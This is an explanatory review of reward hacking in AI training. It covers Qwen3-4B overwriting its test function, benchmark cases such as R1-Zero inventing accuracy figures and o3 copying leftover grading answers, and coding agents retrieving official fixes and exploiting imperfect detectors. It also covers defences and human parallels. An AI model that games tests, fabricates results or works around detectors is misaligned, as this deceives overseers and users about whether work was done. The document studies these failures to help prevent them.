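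This leads to a rule for stopping. An engineer who believes that the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle θ should stop once a step of a given length raises the proxy by less than sin θ times the most that a step of that length could raise it. If θ is 30 degrees, she stops when progress falls to half its maximum rate. In the experiments this rule prevented every decline, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the available reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Anyone who underestimates θ loses the guarantee. People who satisfice stop without such a calculation, and they presumably also give up some real achievement.

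### A small model that learned to replace its tests

The mathematics does not establish what kind of error a real training reward has. In one recent experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming puzzles whose scoring had a deliberate loophole. A function called run_tests() checked each answer, and the model could replace that function by writing its own with the same name. The instructions mentioned run_tests() but did not say that the model could overwrite it.

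Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09 per cent of attempts. After 80 to 100 training steps, exploits outnumbered correct answers in every run. After 200 steps, the model gamed 79 per cent of new puzzles that had the loophole, even when the researchers changed the function's name. It solved another 14 per cent but still wrote a replacement function. A model trained without the loophole gamed almost none.

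If each step used 256 attempts, the exploit turned up about once every four steps at the starting rate of 0.09 per cent. That was often enough for the updates to reinforce it. The runs took about three hours, so the change from almost no gaming to mostly gaming took less than two hours.

The most direct evidence on whether gaming becomes complete comes from late in training. In some runs, answers that were correct but also contained a replacement function became less common, and answers that only gamed the tests took their place. The model was no longer solving some puzzles that it had been able to solve. Both kinds of answer received the same reward, so there was no incentive to keep solving the puzzles, and a program that does nothing is easier to write. However, the scoring function was unusually exposed, and Qwen3-4B could solve only some of the puzzles honestly.

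The researchers also tried to prevent the gaming. When a perfect detector subtracted reward for every exploit, gaming stayed near zero and the model solved more puzzles than one trained with no loophole. With a detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, one of three runs began gaming, and the average gaming rate was 15 per cent. A language model used as the detector was right only about half the time during training, although it had done better on examples collected in advance. Some models learned to exploit the detectors' flaws.

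### Related models before and after reinforcement learning

Qwen3-4B had one loophole available throughout. Two other studies tested whether reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks leads a model to game in settings where it was never trained.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models longer office-style jobs, such as searching service logs or building a small prediction model. Every job could be done honestly, but also had shortcuts of a kind often left open in real testing systems. DeepSeek-V3 gamed in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 2.6) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The two models share a design and initial training on text, but their developers then trained V3 mainly to imitate good examples and R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association, not proof of a cause, because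 the models differ in everything after the initial training.

Reinforcement learning alone does not determine the rate. Anthropic also uses it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gamed none of the standard jobs, with an upper limit of about 1.3 per cent. On harder versions with the same shortcuts, Sonnet gamed 1.8 per cent and Opus 1.2 per cent, while R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 per cent. The rises for the two Claude models are too small to establish individually, but none of the 13 models gamed the harder versions less. The harder versions roughly doubled the length of the honest route, from 12 to 23 commands, and left the shortcuts as short as before.

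The rates in Thaman's study give equal weight to very different degrees of gaming. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a file left over from the grading system, copied the answers out of it and submitted a correct list. In another, R1-Zero was supposed to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the model, invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. A checker that used only the score could not have distinguished R1-Zero's report from honest work.

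The jobs consist of linked steps, and gaming rose abruptly when a chain reached five steps. An agent can check its own work through the fourth step, but the fifth is the first graded on data the agent cannot see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent cannot confirm that it has succeeded.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first to reason at length, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed more in every pair, with rates 32 to 170 per cent higher than the first model's. The eight test settings included a sales agent short of its quota that could log an invalid sale, and a clerk with an empty file who could invent a summary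 of the missing article.

On average, rates rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the gap arose either because the models had been rewarded for similar tricks in their training, which was mostly in mathematics and coding, or because ordinary training in reasoning made them more inclined to look for tricks. They could not examine the training, so they cannot say which is right. Some of the rise may also reflect greater ability, because the earlier models had more trouble making progress in the harder settings, and a model must make some progress in those settings before it can game them.

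Neither study followed one model through training, so neither can show whether gaming would have kept rising with more training. Both also measure how often models game, which is weaker evidence on completeness than the Qwen3-4B runs provide.

### Blocking one exploit at a time

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to repair real software projects, whose recorded history can contain the official fix. The team removed the links to the online copy and the later changes before training, but as the model improved, it learned to recover the fix with various version-control commands. In later stages, it also tried to reconnect the project to its GitHub page or download the code directly.

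The team could not cut off the internet, because honest repairs often need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, they blocked any command that combined the project's address with a download tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. They trained the model both with and without this block. With it, they found no remaining gaming when they read through the model's attempts. The model's average number of exchanges with the software also rose from 50 to 130, which the team took as a sign that it was learning to work on long tasks. They did not publish a gaming rate for either version, and reading a sample by hand can miss exploits that nobody expects.

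In a later paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team counted the shortcuts a model tried during training and recorded whether they worked. Attempts that searched the project's history made up 21 per cent of the total and passed slightly less often than average, because the team had already removed the useful parts. Attempts that found a copy of the solution elsewhere made up only 4 per cent but passed 72 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent overall. Reinforcement learning should strengthen the second shortcut and not the first, even though the first was five times as common. A survey of how often a system tries shortcuts could therefore predict poorly which ones will become dominant.

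The team then added a judge that removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and a monitor that watched how the agent worked. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks passed by gaming fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share passed honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. About 42 per cent of the original passes had come from gaming. Because the total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, a team that tracked only the total would have concluded that the safeguards had made the model worse, even though honest success rose by half.

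Other companies have had similar experiences. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied a working version of the code from a leftover build folder, until the developers removed the folder and restored the original test files before scoring. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes the reverse change. Its developers blocked commands that would fetch the official fix throughout training, and when they lifted the block for a test, the model did slightly worse. They suggest that the model was bad at the exploit because it had never practised it. If they are right, blocking an exploit during training can stop the habit from forming, not just hide it.

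### How poor methods spread through science

An institution can also select for a score over many rounds, even if nobody in it intends to game anything. Smaldino and McElreath argued this in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), using a model in which the proxy is a laboratory's number of publications and the goal is true findings.

In the model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each puts some amount of effort *e* into being careful. More effort reduces false positives but also slows the laboratory down. The false positive rate is

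*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

where *W* is the chance of detecting a true effect. Positive results bring publications. Old laboratories close, the most productive of the rest found new ones, and the new ones inherit their parents' methods with small random changes.

With *W* at 0.8 and *e* at 75, the false positive rate is 5 per cent. Among 1,000 hypotheses, the laboratory finds 80 of the 100 true effects and mistakes 45 of the 900 false ones for real, so 36 per cent of its positive results are wrong. At the minimum effort of 1, the false positive rate is 67 per cent and 88 per cent of positive results are wrong. In the model, a laboratory at minimum effort also completes 1.6 times as many studies and, with its higher false positive rate, produces nearly nine times as many positive results. Selection therefore favours it heavily, and effort falls towards the minimum. In simulations, adding replication,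 in which laboratories retest one another's findings, slowed this decline but did not stop it.

Careless methods spread in the model because they leave more descendants, as rewarded exploits do in reinforcement learning, and no laboratory has to decide to cheat. This decline in methods ends near the point where a positive result provides almost no evidence about whether a hypothesis is true, so the model predicts nearly complete gaming by people too.

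Real science does not seem to have gone as far as the model predicts. Smaldino and McElreath also collected reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences. The average power to detect a small effect was about 24 per cent, and it had not improved in some sixty years despite repeated warnings. Persistently low power is consistent with selection for quantity, but it is not evidence of the collapse in methods that the model predicts. Scientists have colleagues, reviewers and some pride in their work, which are the kinds of constraint that John and colleagues think can hold a failing proxy in check.

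### Speed, trials and repair

Much of the difference between human institutions and machine learning systems may be a matter of speed. Suppose a crude form of training copies only the successful attempts, and honest work succeeds 30 per cent of the time. An exploit that always succeeds and starts at 0.09 per cent of attempts would then make up more than half of them after six rounds. For laboratories, a round might be the ten years or so between a student's joining a group and founding one, so six rounds would take about sixty years. Qwen3-4B needed 80 to 100 much smaller steps, and finished them in under two hours.

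The number of trials differs as widely. If each step had 256 attempts, Qwen3-4B made about 20,000 to 26,000 attempts before exploits took over. A teacher whose pupils take one test a year makes perhaps 30 attempts in a career. Teachers together make thousands each year, but a trick that works in one classroom reaches others only by word of mouth, whereas every attempt in a training run changes the same model. Chicago's teachers responded to higher stakes within a few years, but people can respond only once per test.

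Decades of institutional evidence therefore cover only a few rounds of selection, and gaming may be incomplete in institutions because selection has not run for long. A defender of this evidence can answer that people replace most scores after a few rounds. Whether the comparison holds for machine learning depends on how quickly engineers can replace the scores they train on.

Developers can block an exploit quickly. For years, New York's teachers raised scores that fell just short of a cutoff before the state stopped them, whereas Alibaba's engineers blocked an exploit and trained the model again. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent built to attack the training tasks before the model trains on them. The agent found many exploits that had not appeared in training and that the usual cleaning had missed. The developers kept repairing the tasks until the agent could find no more exploits in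 any of them.

Thaman's repairs were simpler, such as moving the grading files out of reach, checking each step and rejecting malformed answers. They cut gaming across the 13 models from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a reduction of about 88 per cent, and left the success rate almost unchanged. New York achieved a slightly smaller reduction by banning re-marking. Both Thaman's repairs and New York's ban dealt with exploits that were already known.

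Repair helps only if someone notices the failure. Neth considers the rule of optimising a proxy until things start to get worse, then building a better proxy and beginning again. Following it requires knowing whether the true value is rising or falling, which the proxy doesn't show. The Qwen team noticed because they read the agent's attempts, and New York's state officials could see a spike in the scores at the pass mark. The researchers in the Qwen3-4B experiment had a complete set of correct tests to compare with, but most companies that train agents on real work do not. The agent in *MiMo-V2.6* can only show that a system as capable as itself found nothing. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays useful as a model improves, so the tests have to improve with the model. Thaman likewise expects repairs to bring diminishing returns unless the tests keep changing.
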